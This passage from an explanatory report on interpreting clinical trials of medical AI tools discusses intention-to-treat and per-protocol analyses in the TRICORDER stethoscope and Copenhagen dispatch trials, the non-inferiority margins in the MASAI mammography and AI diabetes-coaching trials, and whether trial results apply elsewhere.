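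The same 13 hours would be very valuable in other settings, such as stroke care. Drugs that dissolve the clot can treat some strokes, but usually only within a few hours, so a program that got brain scans read 13 hours sooner could prevent lifelong disability. To judge a time saving, readers need to know how long the whole wait is and whether the next step can start earlier.

### When a better process is worth having anyway

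Supporters of these tools can fairly argue that some process gains are worthwhile even if they make patients no healthier. Waiting for a result is frightening, so a shorter wait would itself be a benefit, and LungIMPACT's trial registry entry lists this as a possible one. But the trial measured when the radiologist finished the report, and patients may hear the result days later from their general practitioner. To claim this benefit, researchers would need to record when patients got their results, or ask them how worried they were.

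Freed staff time is also a benefit in itself, as long as radiologists don't miss more cancers, but LungIMPACT did not measure it. Moving a scan up the queue can get it reported sooner without reducing the time a radiologist spends on it, and Woznitza and colleagues warn that prioritisation may add to the work. In the pooled trials of polyp-finding software, colonoscopies took about half a minute longer with the software than without it. A company that promises to free staff time should be able to show how many minutes staff spend on each scan or examination, with and without its product.

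## The effect of offering a tool and the effect of using it

LungIMPACT's program read every chest X-ray, whether or not the radiologists wanted its help. Many other tools have no effect until a clinician uses them or acts on their advice. A trial of such a tool can measure the effect of offering it, which includes patients on whom nobody uses it, or the effect of using it, which covers only the patients on whom clinicians do.

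A health service deciding whether to buy a tool mainly needs to know the effect of offering it, because the service can buy devices but can't make every doctor use them. A patient about to have an examination would rather know the effect of using the tool, as would an engineer trying to work out whether the tool caused a disappointing result.

### Comparing groups as randomised or by use

An intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of offering a tool. Researchers compare the groups as they were randomized, so a practice that never uses its new device still counts in the intervention group. Counting it there keeps the groups alike apart from random differences.

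A per-protocol analysis compares only the people whose treatment followed the trial's written plan, or protocol. It is meant to estimate the effect of using a treatment, but people's choices help decide who is included in the comparison. In the Coronary Drug Project, a heart trial that began in the 1960s, about 15% of the men who took most of their placebo capsules died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who took fewer. The capsules contained no drug, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

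Clinicians choose which patients to examine with a diagnostic tool. Suppose two practices have 10,000 patients each, and one gets a device that does nothing. In each practice, 400 patients have become breathless. Doctors will diagnose heart failure in 40 of them this year, and in 10 of the other 9,600. The doctors with the device use it on 100 breathless patients and 100 others. About 10 of those 200 patients (5%) will be diagnosed with heart failure, compared with 0.5% of all patients at the other practice, so the useless device seems to increase detection tenfold. An intention-to-treat analysis would compare all the patients at each practice, count 50 diagnoses in both, and find no effect.

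Researchers try to correct for this by matching each patient who had the examination with a similar patient from the control group. Matching works only if the medical records contain the factors that led the doctor to use the device.

### The TRICORDER trial

A British trial of an AI stethoscope found very different effects for offering the tool and for using it. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple electrocardiogram. Three algorithms then check for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes) and heart valve disease. Doctors often discover heart failure, in which the heart doesn't pump blood properly, only after an emergency hospital admission, so the researchers hoped the stethoscope would help general practitioners find it earlier.

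Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 general practices and reported the results in The Lancet, in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. The 96 practices given the stethoscope had 701,933 registered patients, and the 109 that continued with usual care had 851,242. The primary outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records over 12 months. A second main outcome was whether doctors made those diagnoses in the community or during a hospital admission.

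When the groups were compared as randomised, the rate of heart failure diagnoses in the stethoscope group was 0.94 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The place of diagnosis did not differ significantly either. The per-protocol analysis, which compared patients who had an AI stethoscope examination with similar patients from control practices, gave very different results. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) quotes this analysis from the paper.

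| New diagnoses | Ratio as randomised | Ratio among patients examined with the device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | No significant increase | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant increase | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) |

The two missing ratios come from Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, who reports only that neither increase was significant.

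"Per-protocol" is an odd name for the last column. The trial's protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), which has the same main title as the Lancet paper, let each clinician decide whether to use the stethoscope, so a practice whose doctors never used it was also following the protocol.

The raw counts look slightly worse for the device than the published ratio. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an article from Imperial College London, gives 1,342 new cases of heart failure in the stethoscope group and 1,984 in the control group. Per registered patient, the ratio between the groups is 0.82. The published ratio of 0.94 presumably allows for differences between the practices. Neither ratio suggests an increase in new cases with the device.

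### What 12,725 examinations could change

The practices recorded 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope. Even if each examination was of a different patient, only 1.8% of their registered patients were examined with it. The 972 clinicians who used the device averaged about 13 examinations each, or roughly one a month.

An effect on so few patients almost disappears in a comparison of whole practices. The arithmetic is:

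practice-wide ratio = 1 + s × (R − 1)

R is the ratio of diagnoses with the device to diagnoses without it among the patients examined, and s is the share of the practice's heart failure diagnoses that would have come from those patients without the device. s is 1.8% if those patients have an average risk of heart failure, and about 9% if their risk is five times the average. The table shows what the trial should have found if the device multiplied detection by 2.33.

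| Risk among patients examined | Share of diagnoses (s) | Expected practice-wide ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.8% | 1.02 |
| Twice the average | 3.6% | 1.05 |
| Five times the average | 9.1% | 1.12 |
| Ten times the average | 18.1% | 1.24 |

The protocol describes a 22% increase in diagnoses as clinically meaningful. If the 1.8% of patients examined with the device were at average risk, it would have had to multiply detection among them by 13 to produce that increase overall.

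Doctors used the stethoscope more on average than the researchers had expected, which counts against low use as an explanation for the result. Kelshiker and colleagues had planned for at least 60 stethoscope examinations per practice per year, and the practices averaged about 133. They had also set an average below five recordings a month as a reason to step in, and the actual average was 11. A few keen practices may account for much of the use.

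The problem was partly in the trial's plan. Its sample-size calculation assumes 6,000 patients in each group and 0.62 diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year, which gives about four diagnoses in the control group and five with the hoped-for increase. No trial could detect a difference that small. The trial's result is much more precise because it counted diagnoses among all registered patients, who had more than 3,300 in total.

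### How the result reached the public

Before the trial, Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* said the study would determine whether "providing GPs with the tool" could increase early detection, which is a question about the effect of offering it. The protocol's statistical section likewise describes a planned intention-to-treat comparison of the groups and does not mention a per-protocol comparison.

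The first results to reach the public, from a conference talk in Madrid in August 2025 (Bachtiger's *TRICORDER*, 2025), were about the effect of using the tool. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reported that patients examined with the device were twice as likely to get a heart failure diagnosis. The charity, which helped to fund the trial, did not describe this result as a randomised comparison. It disclosed that 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or used it infrequently after 12 months, and that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it.

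Euronews (2025) also wrongly reported that the study included more than 1.5 million patients with symptoms of heart failure. That figure is the number of people registered with the practices, whether or not they were ill.

The abstract of the Lancet paper, published in January 2026, reports the intention-to-treat result first, then describes use of the stethoscope as "independently associated" with higher detection. In statistics, this means that the association remained after adjustment for other measured factors, but readers could easily take it to mean that the device caused the increase.

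The Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* opens by saying that the device spots these conditions "faster and more frequently". Its third paragraph reports that the device did not significantly increase diagnoses overall. The article says this was "primarily because many physicians did not use the device consistently". That may be true, but the trial did not test it, because it randomised which practices got the stethoscope, not which doctors used it.

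The manufacturer's account is the most misleading. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) gives the increases among examined patients but omits that detection did not rise in the practices as a whole. It calls the study one of the largest "real-world randomized evaluations" of its kind, although the figures it reports are not from the randomised comparison. It also quotes Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior author, as saying that the findings affirm that AI can "improve population-level outcomes", even though detection did not improve across the trial's population of 1.5 million.

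Thomas Lumley, the biostatistician who wrote the StatsChat article, points out that the trial had finished by the time of the conference and that only the analysis had changed. He concludes that there is no good evidence of a benefit from a doctor having the device, and that for heart failure there is evidence against a meaningful benefit, because the interval's upper limit is a 2% increase. He credits the researchers and The Lancet for putting the randomised comparison first. His account is the most accurate of these, though the result is less surprising given how few patients had the examination.

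### Could the stethoscope work if doctors used it more?

There is a reasonable case for taking the 2.33 seriously, because the stethoscope can only help patients who are examined with it, and the reasons doctors gave for not using it seem fixable. Kelshiker says in Imperial's article that it added steps and did not fit well with practices' record systems. Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia told Hinze that the overall result did not necessarily mean the technology had failed. If a better design led more doctors to use the stethoscope, the figure for examined patients might show what practices could gain.

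Other research makes a real effect plausible. Hinze also describes a study in which 357 people were examined with both kinds of stethoscope. Trained co-ordinators, not the general practitioners, used the AI version. It picked up 12 of the 13 people with audible valve disease, compared with six for the ordinary stethoscope. The numbers are tiny, and several of the researchers had worked for the manufacturer. EAGLE, the randomised American trial of software that reads electrocardiograms, is better evidence. It found about a third more diagnoses of weakly pumping hearts with the software.

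But an increase of a third is much smaller than 2.33 would suggest, and how the researchers chose the comparison patients could account for much of the gap. According to StatsChat, these patients needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation, for any reason, whether or not the doctor used a stethoscope. A doctor who listens to a breathless patient's chest may already suspect heart failure, and may order a blood test whatever the device shows. The analysis also included only about half of the patients examined with the device, because the researchers could not link the rest to their records.

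Florian Klinglmueller, in a comment on StatsChat, notes that the patients examined with the device were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. Matching can adjust for these differences because they are recorded, but it can't adjust for a doctor's hunch about a patient. Klinglmueller also objects to judging a diagnostic tool by the number of diagnoses, because doctors who made extra diagnoses at random would raise that number too.

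The trial's randomised result is evidence against a true doubling of detection. The British Heart Foundation says the patients examined had breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, so their risk of heart failure was probably well above average. If their risk was five times the average and the device multiplied detection by 2.33, diagnoses should have risen by about 12% across the stethoscope practices. Even at twice the average risk, the rise would have been about 5%. Both figures are above the confidence interval's upper limit of 2%.

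This check is rough because some patients had their examination late in the year, which left less time for a diagnosis to follow, and because differences between practices could hide an increase of a few per cent. Still, the two results are much more consistent with each other if the device increased detection among examined patients by about a quarter, as the lower end of the per-protocol interval would allow, than if it more than doubled detection.

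If doctors used the stethoscope more, the next 10,000 examinations would probably find fewer cases than the first 10,000, because doctors presumably tried it first on the patients who worried them most. After this trial, a health service has good reason not to expect more diagnoses from simply handing out the device, though researchers have some reason to test a version that is easier to use.

In a better test, doctors would choose whom to examine, and whether they saw the AI's reading would then be randomly determined. That way, the doctors' choices would affect both groups equally.

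### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

The Danish trial of software that monitors emergency calls used a design much like this. Every second, the software estimates the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues randomised only the calls that the software flagged as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert in half of these calls, and in the other half the software recorded the alert without showing it.

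The software processed 169,049 calls, of which only about 0.7% concerned a cardiac arrest that ambulance crews had not witnessed. Comparing all calls would have diluted any effect even more than TRICORDER did. Blomberg and colleagues analysed 654 calls in which the software had raised an alert and a national registry later confirmed the arrest. Excluding the false alarms after randomisation did not bias the comparison, because seeing an alert could not change whether the patient's heart had already stopped.

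Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. The difference was not significant (p = 0.15), and a standard calculation gives it a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the software typically raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier.

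The analysis included only arrests that the software had detected, so dispatchers who followed every alert would have recognised all of them. The researchers based the sample size on a gap of 10 percentage points between the software and unaided dispatchers in an earlier study, which in effect assumed that dispatchers would always follow the software. In the trial, dispatchers missed 22 arrests with the alert on their screens.

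The dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, since 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts in their group (82%) were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert in both groups would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each extra arrest. They suggest more training for dispatchers and more accurate alerts. Better alerts may not be enough, since the Kenyan clinical officers often did not fully follow AI Consult's red alerts, most of which were sound.

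Comparing calls by whether dispatchers followed the Danish software's alerts would have made it look perfect. Dispatchers who followed an alert had to treat the call as a suspected cardiac arrest, so they "recognised" the arrest in 100% of those calls.

### Hospital alerts and the CoMET display

Hospital studies that sort patients by how staff responded to an alert also have a timing problem. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 ward patients for whom software had predicted a high risk of cardiac arrest. It compared the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest, who counted as usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second.

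Under this rule, a patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had come to reassess them, would have counted as usual care. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in the first group and 31 in the second. If about half of the 31 happened before staff could respond, excluding those early arrests would remove the difference. The study adjusted for differences between patients, but that does not solve this problem unless the researchers also dealt with early arrests separately.

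The University of Virginia's trial of CoMET, a display that shows hospital staff patients' risk scores, avoids the problem by assigning patients before anyone responds. The protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, covers every patient admitted to an 85-bed heart ward over 20 months and randomises by room. In some rooms, staff see the score, enter it in the patient's record and mention it on ward rounds. In the other rooms, they do none of this. Patients in both groups get ordinary heart monitoring when a doctor orders it.

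Staff have to do much more under this design than in TRICORDER, so they are less likely to overlook the tool. The design still tests the effect of offering CoMET, because it does not randomise how nurses respond to a rising score. The offer includes the charting and the discussion on rounds, so a hospital that only put up the screens could not count on the same result. Staff who look after both kinds of room may also carry habits from one to the other, which would make the display's effect look smaller.

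An analysis that includes every patient can still be biased if the groups were not randomized. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, by Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, compared a children's intensive care unit before and after it installed the CoMET display. Cardiac arrests were less common afterward, but the difference was not statistically significant. Like an intention-to-treat analysis, the study estimated the effect of offering the display, but anything else that changed in the unit over the same period could also have affected the number of arrests.

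## Trials designed to show that AI is no worse

Most of the trials so far set out to show that a tool improves on current care, but a tool that only matches current care can still be worth having. Suppose two radiologists check every X-ray for broken bones, and a hospital wants software to replace one of them. If the software catches as many fractures as that radiologist did, patients are no better off, but the hospital halves the time its radiologists spend reading these X-rays.

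No trial can show that two methods are exactly equal, because a confidence interval always has some width. Researchers therefore run a non-inferiority trial. They set in advance the largest loss of performance they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and check whether the confidence interval rules out a bigger loss.

### Reading the interval against the margin

Suppose the two radiologists together miss 5% of fractures, and the hospital would accept up to 2 percentage points more. The table shows four possible results.

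| 95% confidence interval for the change in missed fractures | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 3 points fewer to 1 point more | Non-inferior |
| 1.5 points fewer to 1.5 points more | Equivalent |
| 3.5 points fewer to 0.5 points fewer | Superior |
| 1 point fewer to 4 points more | Inconclusive |

In every case but the last, the software passes because the interval ends below an increase of 2 points in misses. Researchers can call it equivalent only if they also rule out a reduction of more than 2 points, and superior only if the whole interval lies on the side of fewer misses.

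The software could be missing 9% of fractures instead of 5%, so the inconclusive result does not show that it performed as well as the radiologist.

A tool can be both significantly worse and non-inferior. If the interval for the increase in missed fractures ran from 0.5 to 1.5 points, the software would almost certainly miss more fractures, but by an amount the hospital had agreed to accept.

### How researchers choose a margin

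The margin has to be smaller than the benefit of current care. If a second radiologist catches only one more fracture in every 100, a tool that detects nothing could replace that radiologist and stay within a 2-point margin. Researchers therefore usually look up how much better current care is than no care, and require the new method to keep a good part of that benefit, often half. They then decide how much loss the savings justify, which is a value judgement on which patients may disagree with the hospital, since the hospital gets the savings.

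A loose margin makes non-inferiority easier to show. With a margin of 5 points, the inconclusive result in the table would count as non-inferior. Losses can also build up if each new tool only has to be non-inferior to the last one. If two successive tools each let through 20% more errors than the one before, the second would let through 44% more than the original standard.

Sloppy conduct also makes these trials easier to pass, because mistakes that blur the difference between the groups help the tool. In a trial that looks for an improvement, the same mistakes usually count against the tool, so researchers have a reason to avoid them. Suppose that, in a non-inferiority trial, the software really misses 8% of fractures, 3 points more than the control group and outside the margin. The difference shrinks to 1.5 points if radiologists in the software group ask a colleague to check half of the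 X-rays, or if staff record only half of the missed fractures in each group. A large trial would then probably pass a tool that should have failed.

An intention-to-treat analysis doesn't solve this, because it counts the X-rays that a colleague checked as if the software had replaced the second reader. Many researchers add a per-protocol analysis, but it has the same selection problems that distorted the stethoscope results. The conclusion is safer if both analyses lead to it.

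### The MASAI trial

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and the second reading adds little for most women. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

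The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could make most second readings of mammograms unnecessary. A computer randomly assigned women at four Swedish screening sites to two groups after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

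The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after the examination. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, but their rate is still a surrogate for deaths. Lång and colleagues weighed interval cancers against workload and set the margin at a 20% increase in the interval cancer rate.

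*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The trial randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 of them. The counts below come from the Lancet press release, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces.

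| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading was non-inferior because the upper limit of the interval was below 1.20, the threshold set by the 20% margin.

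### How close the result was

The trial only just passed. A standard calculation from the counts reproduces the published confidence interval. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.21, which would have been too high to pass. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper limit would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have been inconclusive even though the two methods had performed identically.

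If the two methods were equal, the trial would therefore have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing non-inferiority. An 80% chance would have required about half a million women. Lång and colleagues had expected at least an 80% chance with 100,000 women, so they must have made other assumptions, perhaps that AI would reduce interval cancers.

The margin was also fairly wide. Twenty per cent more interval cancers would mean 0.35 more per 1,000 women, or one more for every 2,800. If the second reading finds only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000, the margin would allow screening to lose most of that benefit. Some of those extra cancers, if missed, would not have appeared within two years, so even a single reading without AI might have stayed within the margin.

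Another possible weakness is that the same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. Anything they learned from the software's marks could have improved their reading in the control group, which would make the two groups' results more alike.

These are reasons not to rely on the interval cancer result alone. The number of cancers found at screening is more reassuring. If removing most second readings had caused radiologists to overlook more cancers, they should have found fewer at screening, but they found 29% more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 9% to 51% more, so a decrease is unlikely.

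### The "12% reduction"

In the trial, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers than the control group, but the p-value was 0.41, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Many reports still presented the trial as showing that AI prevents interval cancers. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* is typical, and the Lancet press release and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* give the same figure. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrongly reported "significant decreases". The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

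Lång and colleagues planned to test for superiority as well as non-inferiority, but the trial did not show superiority. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The reduction is also small in absolute terms, at 0.21 per 1,000 women screened, or about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800. The confidence interval runs from about one fewer for every 1,600 women to one more for every 3,200.

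The press release's headline says that AI results in fewer aggressive and advanced cancers. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 38 large interval cancers, compared with 59 and 48 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. The difference in aggressive cancers is larger, but a simple test gives it a p-value of about 0.11.

### Higher sensitivity and the question of overdiagnosis

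The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

sensitivity = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

The AI group's sensitivity is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About 70% of the improvement over the control group's 73.8% therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

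Finding those extra cancers helps patients only if earlier treatment makes a difference. Because the trial randomised the women, the two groups should develop about the same number of cancers over time. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If AI had only caught cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, there would have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

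Most of the extra cancers, then, would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have harmed the woman, who now has unnecessary surgery and perhaps radiotherapy. Sánchez points out that the trial's analyses measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

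The types of extra cancer found give some indication of whether they were overdiagnosed. In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and many such cancers never do. In the full trial, according to Lund University, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This finding makes overdiagnosis less likely to explain most of the increase, but small invasive cancers can also grow too slowly to cause harm, especially in older women.

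Later screening rounds could help show whether AI found cancers early or found harmless ones. If it found them early, the next rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group, and the gap of 65 should close. If the gap stays open for many years, overdiagnosis is the likely reason. This test depends on how radiologists read both groups' later mammograms. If the clinics start using AI for everyone, it will find the control group's harmless cancers too, and the gap will close even if overdiagnosis is common. A fall in large or advanced cancers in later rounds would be better evidence that women benefit.

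### The case for using AI in breast screening

Gommers and colleagues conclude that clinics may consider using AI-supported reading. This conclusion does not depend on the 12%, because radiologists using AI found more cancers with much less reading, and the false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups. In the interim analysis, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 83,231. The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the time saved could be smaller if each reading takes longer with the software's marks on the screen.

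This is a good case for using AI in a screening service that can't find enough radiologists. The service can accept some uncertainty about interval cancers because the alternative may be long delays or no second reading. The case is weaker where double reading works well and radiologists are available, since overdiagnosis could outweigh a benefit that the trial has not yet shown.

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening. Lång, the trial's lead researcher, recommends continuous monitoring and says in the press release that further screening rounds and a cost-effectiveness analysis will clarify the long-term benefits and risks.

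A larger trial in England is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says that recruitment has begun. If half of those women had AI-supported reading and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, the trial could estimate the ratio of interval cancer rates between the two groups to within about 12%, compared with about 35% in MASAI.

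### An app instead of a diabetes coach

The American trial of an AI-based lifestyle programme had a similar aim. In that trial, 31.7% of people using the programme reached the goal, compared with 31.9% of those with human coaches. Courses with human coaches can help people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is higher than normal, to avoid type 2 diabetes. But Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024) report in the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, that the United States has only about one recognised programme for every 45,000 affected adults, and that 2.4% of eligible adults take part. An app that was only as effective as the coaches could reach many more people.

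Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomised 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight. Half were referred to an app that adapts its messages to the user's behaviour, and half to a year-long course with a human coach, delivered remotely. To count as a success, participants had to avoid diabetes-range blood sugar and meet at least one of three targets after a year:

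- They lost at least 5% of their weight.
- They lost at least 4% and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week.
- Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, fell by at least 0.2 percentage points.

The app's success rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, and the one-sided 95% confidence limit was 8.2 points lower. This was within the 15-point margin, so the app was non-inferior. A one-sided limit is a slightly easier test than the usual two-sided interval, but the app would have passed that too, because the interval would run from about 9.7 points lower to 9.3 points higher.

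The margin of 15 percentage points deserves more scrutiny than the result, because coaching had a success rate of only 31.9% and the margin would have allowed the app to lose almost half of those successes. The researchers had assumed a 50% success rate in each group when they calculated the sample size, and at that rate the same margin would have been a loss of less than a third. They expected the true rate to be 30% to 40% but used 50% because it required the largest sample. In explaining the sample size, they do not say why a loss of 15 points would be acceptable.

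The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either programme helped. Some people would have met the blood sugar target anyway, since a fall of 0.2 points is small enough to come from ordinary variation between tests. If 20% would have succeeded without any programme, coaching added only 12 points, and an app that was worse than nothing could have fallen within the margin. The actual result was better, making a loss of more than about 8 points unlikely, but in this example the app might still provide only a third of the benefit of coaching. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) goes too far when it says that the app "reduced the risk of diabetes similarly" to human-led programmes.

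The app's main advantage was that more people used it. After referral, 93.4% started the app and 82.7% started the coach-led course. The review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 63.9% completed the app programme and 50.3% completed the course. Assuming that only people who started could succeed, the success rate among starters was 34% with the app and 39% with a coach. Coaching may therefore work slightly better for people who start, though the two groups of starters may differ in other ways.

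The app's advantage could be larger outside the trial. The researchers paid for the coached courses and paused randomisation whenever no course was due to start within 30 days, so people referred to a coach faced fewer obstacles than usual.

Ceccarelli and colleagues labelled this trial "neutral" because the groups did not differ significantly. By that rule, MASAI would also be neutral, as would any other non-inferiority trial that succeeded without also showing superiority. They did not apply the rule consistently, since they labelled as positive a trial in which AI-supported therapy for back pain was non-inferior to therapy by telephone and took about half as much of the therapists' time.

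An AI programme that matches human coaches on weight and blood sugar may still fall short in other ways. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* discusses later research on what patients think of such programmes, and stresses how much they value human contact. Coaching may also no longer be the right comparator. A physician who reviewed the trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues for a McMaster University rating service asked how either programme would compare with GLP-1 drugs, the newer weight-loss injections, and expected the drugs to do appreciably better.

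## Whether a result holds in other clinics and for newer software

Applicability is how well a trial's result predicts what a tool would do in a given place. Most trials of AI tools test one version of a tool with particular staff and patients, but the people who read the results usually work somewhere else and would be buying something newer. Changes in treatment can also make a result out of date, as new weight-loss drugs may already have done to the trial of diabetes coaching.

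### What can differ between a trial and a clinic

| Part of applicability | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Patients | Researchers test a sepsis alert in intensive care, and a hospital buys it for ordinary wards |
| Baseline quality of care | The hospital already treats sepsis faster than the trial sites did |
| Staff skill | The trial's doctors had each done 2,000 colonoscopies, and the clinic's are still learning |
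| Workflow | Nurses in the trial discussed the risk score on every ward round, and the hospital only puts up a screen |
| Comparator | A better treatment has replaced the one the control group got |
| Software version | The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o at one private clinic network in 2025, and a clinic would now install a newer model |

Staff may also use the tool less than the trial's clinicians did, which can shrink an effect to almost nothing.

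Differences between patients matter even if the tool works equally well for all of them. Suppose a sepsis alert cuts deaths by 20% in every hospital that uses it.

| Where | Deaths without the alert | Deaths with it | Patients per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 30% | 24% | 17 |
| General ward | 5% | 4% | 100 |
| Day surgery | 0.2% | 0.16% | 2,500 |

The alert prevents 150 times as many deaths per patient in intensive care as in day surgery. A hospital can calculate how many deaths the alert would prevent per patient by multiplying its own death rate by the trial's relative reduction.

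The calculation assumes that the relative effect stays the same, which is less likely when the quality of care differs between hospitals. Suppose 10% of patients with sepsis die if they get antibiotics promptly and 16% die if they get them late, and the alert turns half of the late treatments into prompt ones. In a hospital that treats half of its patients promptly, mortality falls from 13% to 11.5%, a relative reduction of about 12%. In a hospital that already treats 90% promptly, there are fewer late treatments to correct, so mortality falls only from 10.6% to 10.3%, a relative reduction of about 3%.

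### Who gains most from polyp-finding software?

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found some evidence that less skilled staff gain more from AI, but the results were inconsistent. In the Taiwanese colonoscopy trial, less experienced doctors' adenoma detection rate was about 10 percentage points higher with the software. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports a larger difference among trainees, who found adenomas in 51.5% of people when they used the software and 27.2% when they did not. But the trainees did only 114 examinations, and a standard calculation gives the difference a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 44 percentage points.

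*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial in which the software raised detection significantly among experts, from 47.3% to 59.9%, but not among doctors who had done 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer. Detection among all the doctors together rose by almost the same amount, from 46.6% to 59.1%, so the less experienced doctors must have gained about as much as the experts, unless they did a very different share of the examinations with the software than without it. Their result probably missed significance because there were too few of them. To claim that one group gains more than another, researchers need to test the difference between the two gains, and most trials are too small to do that.

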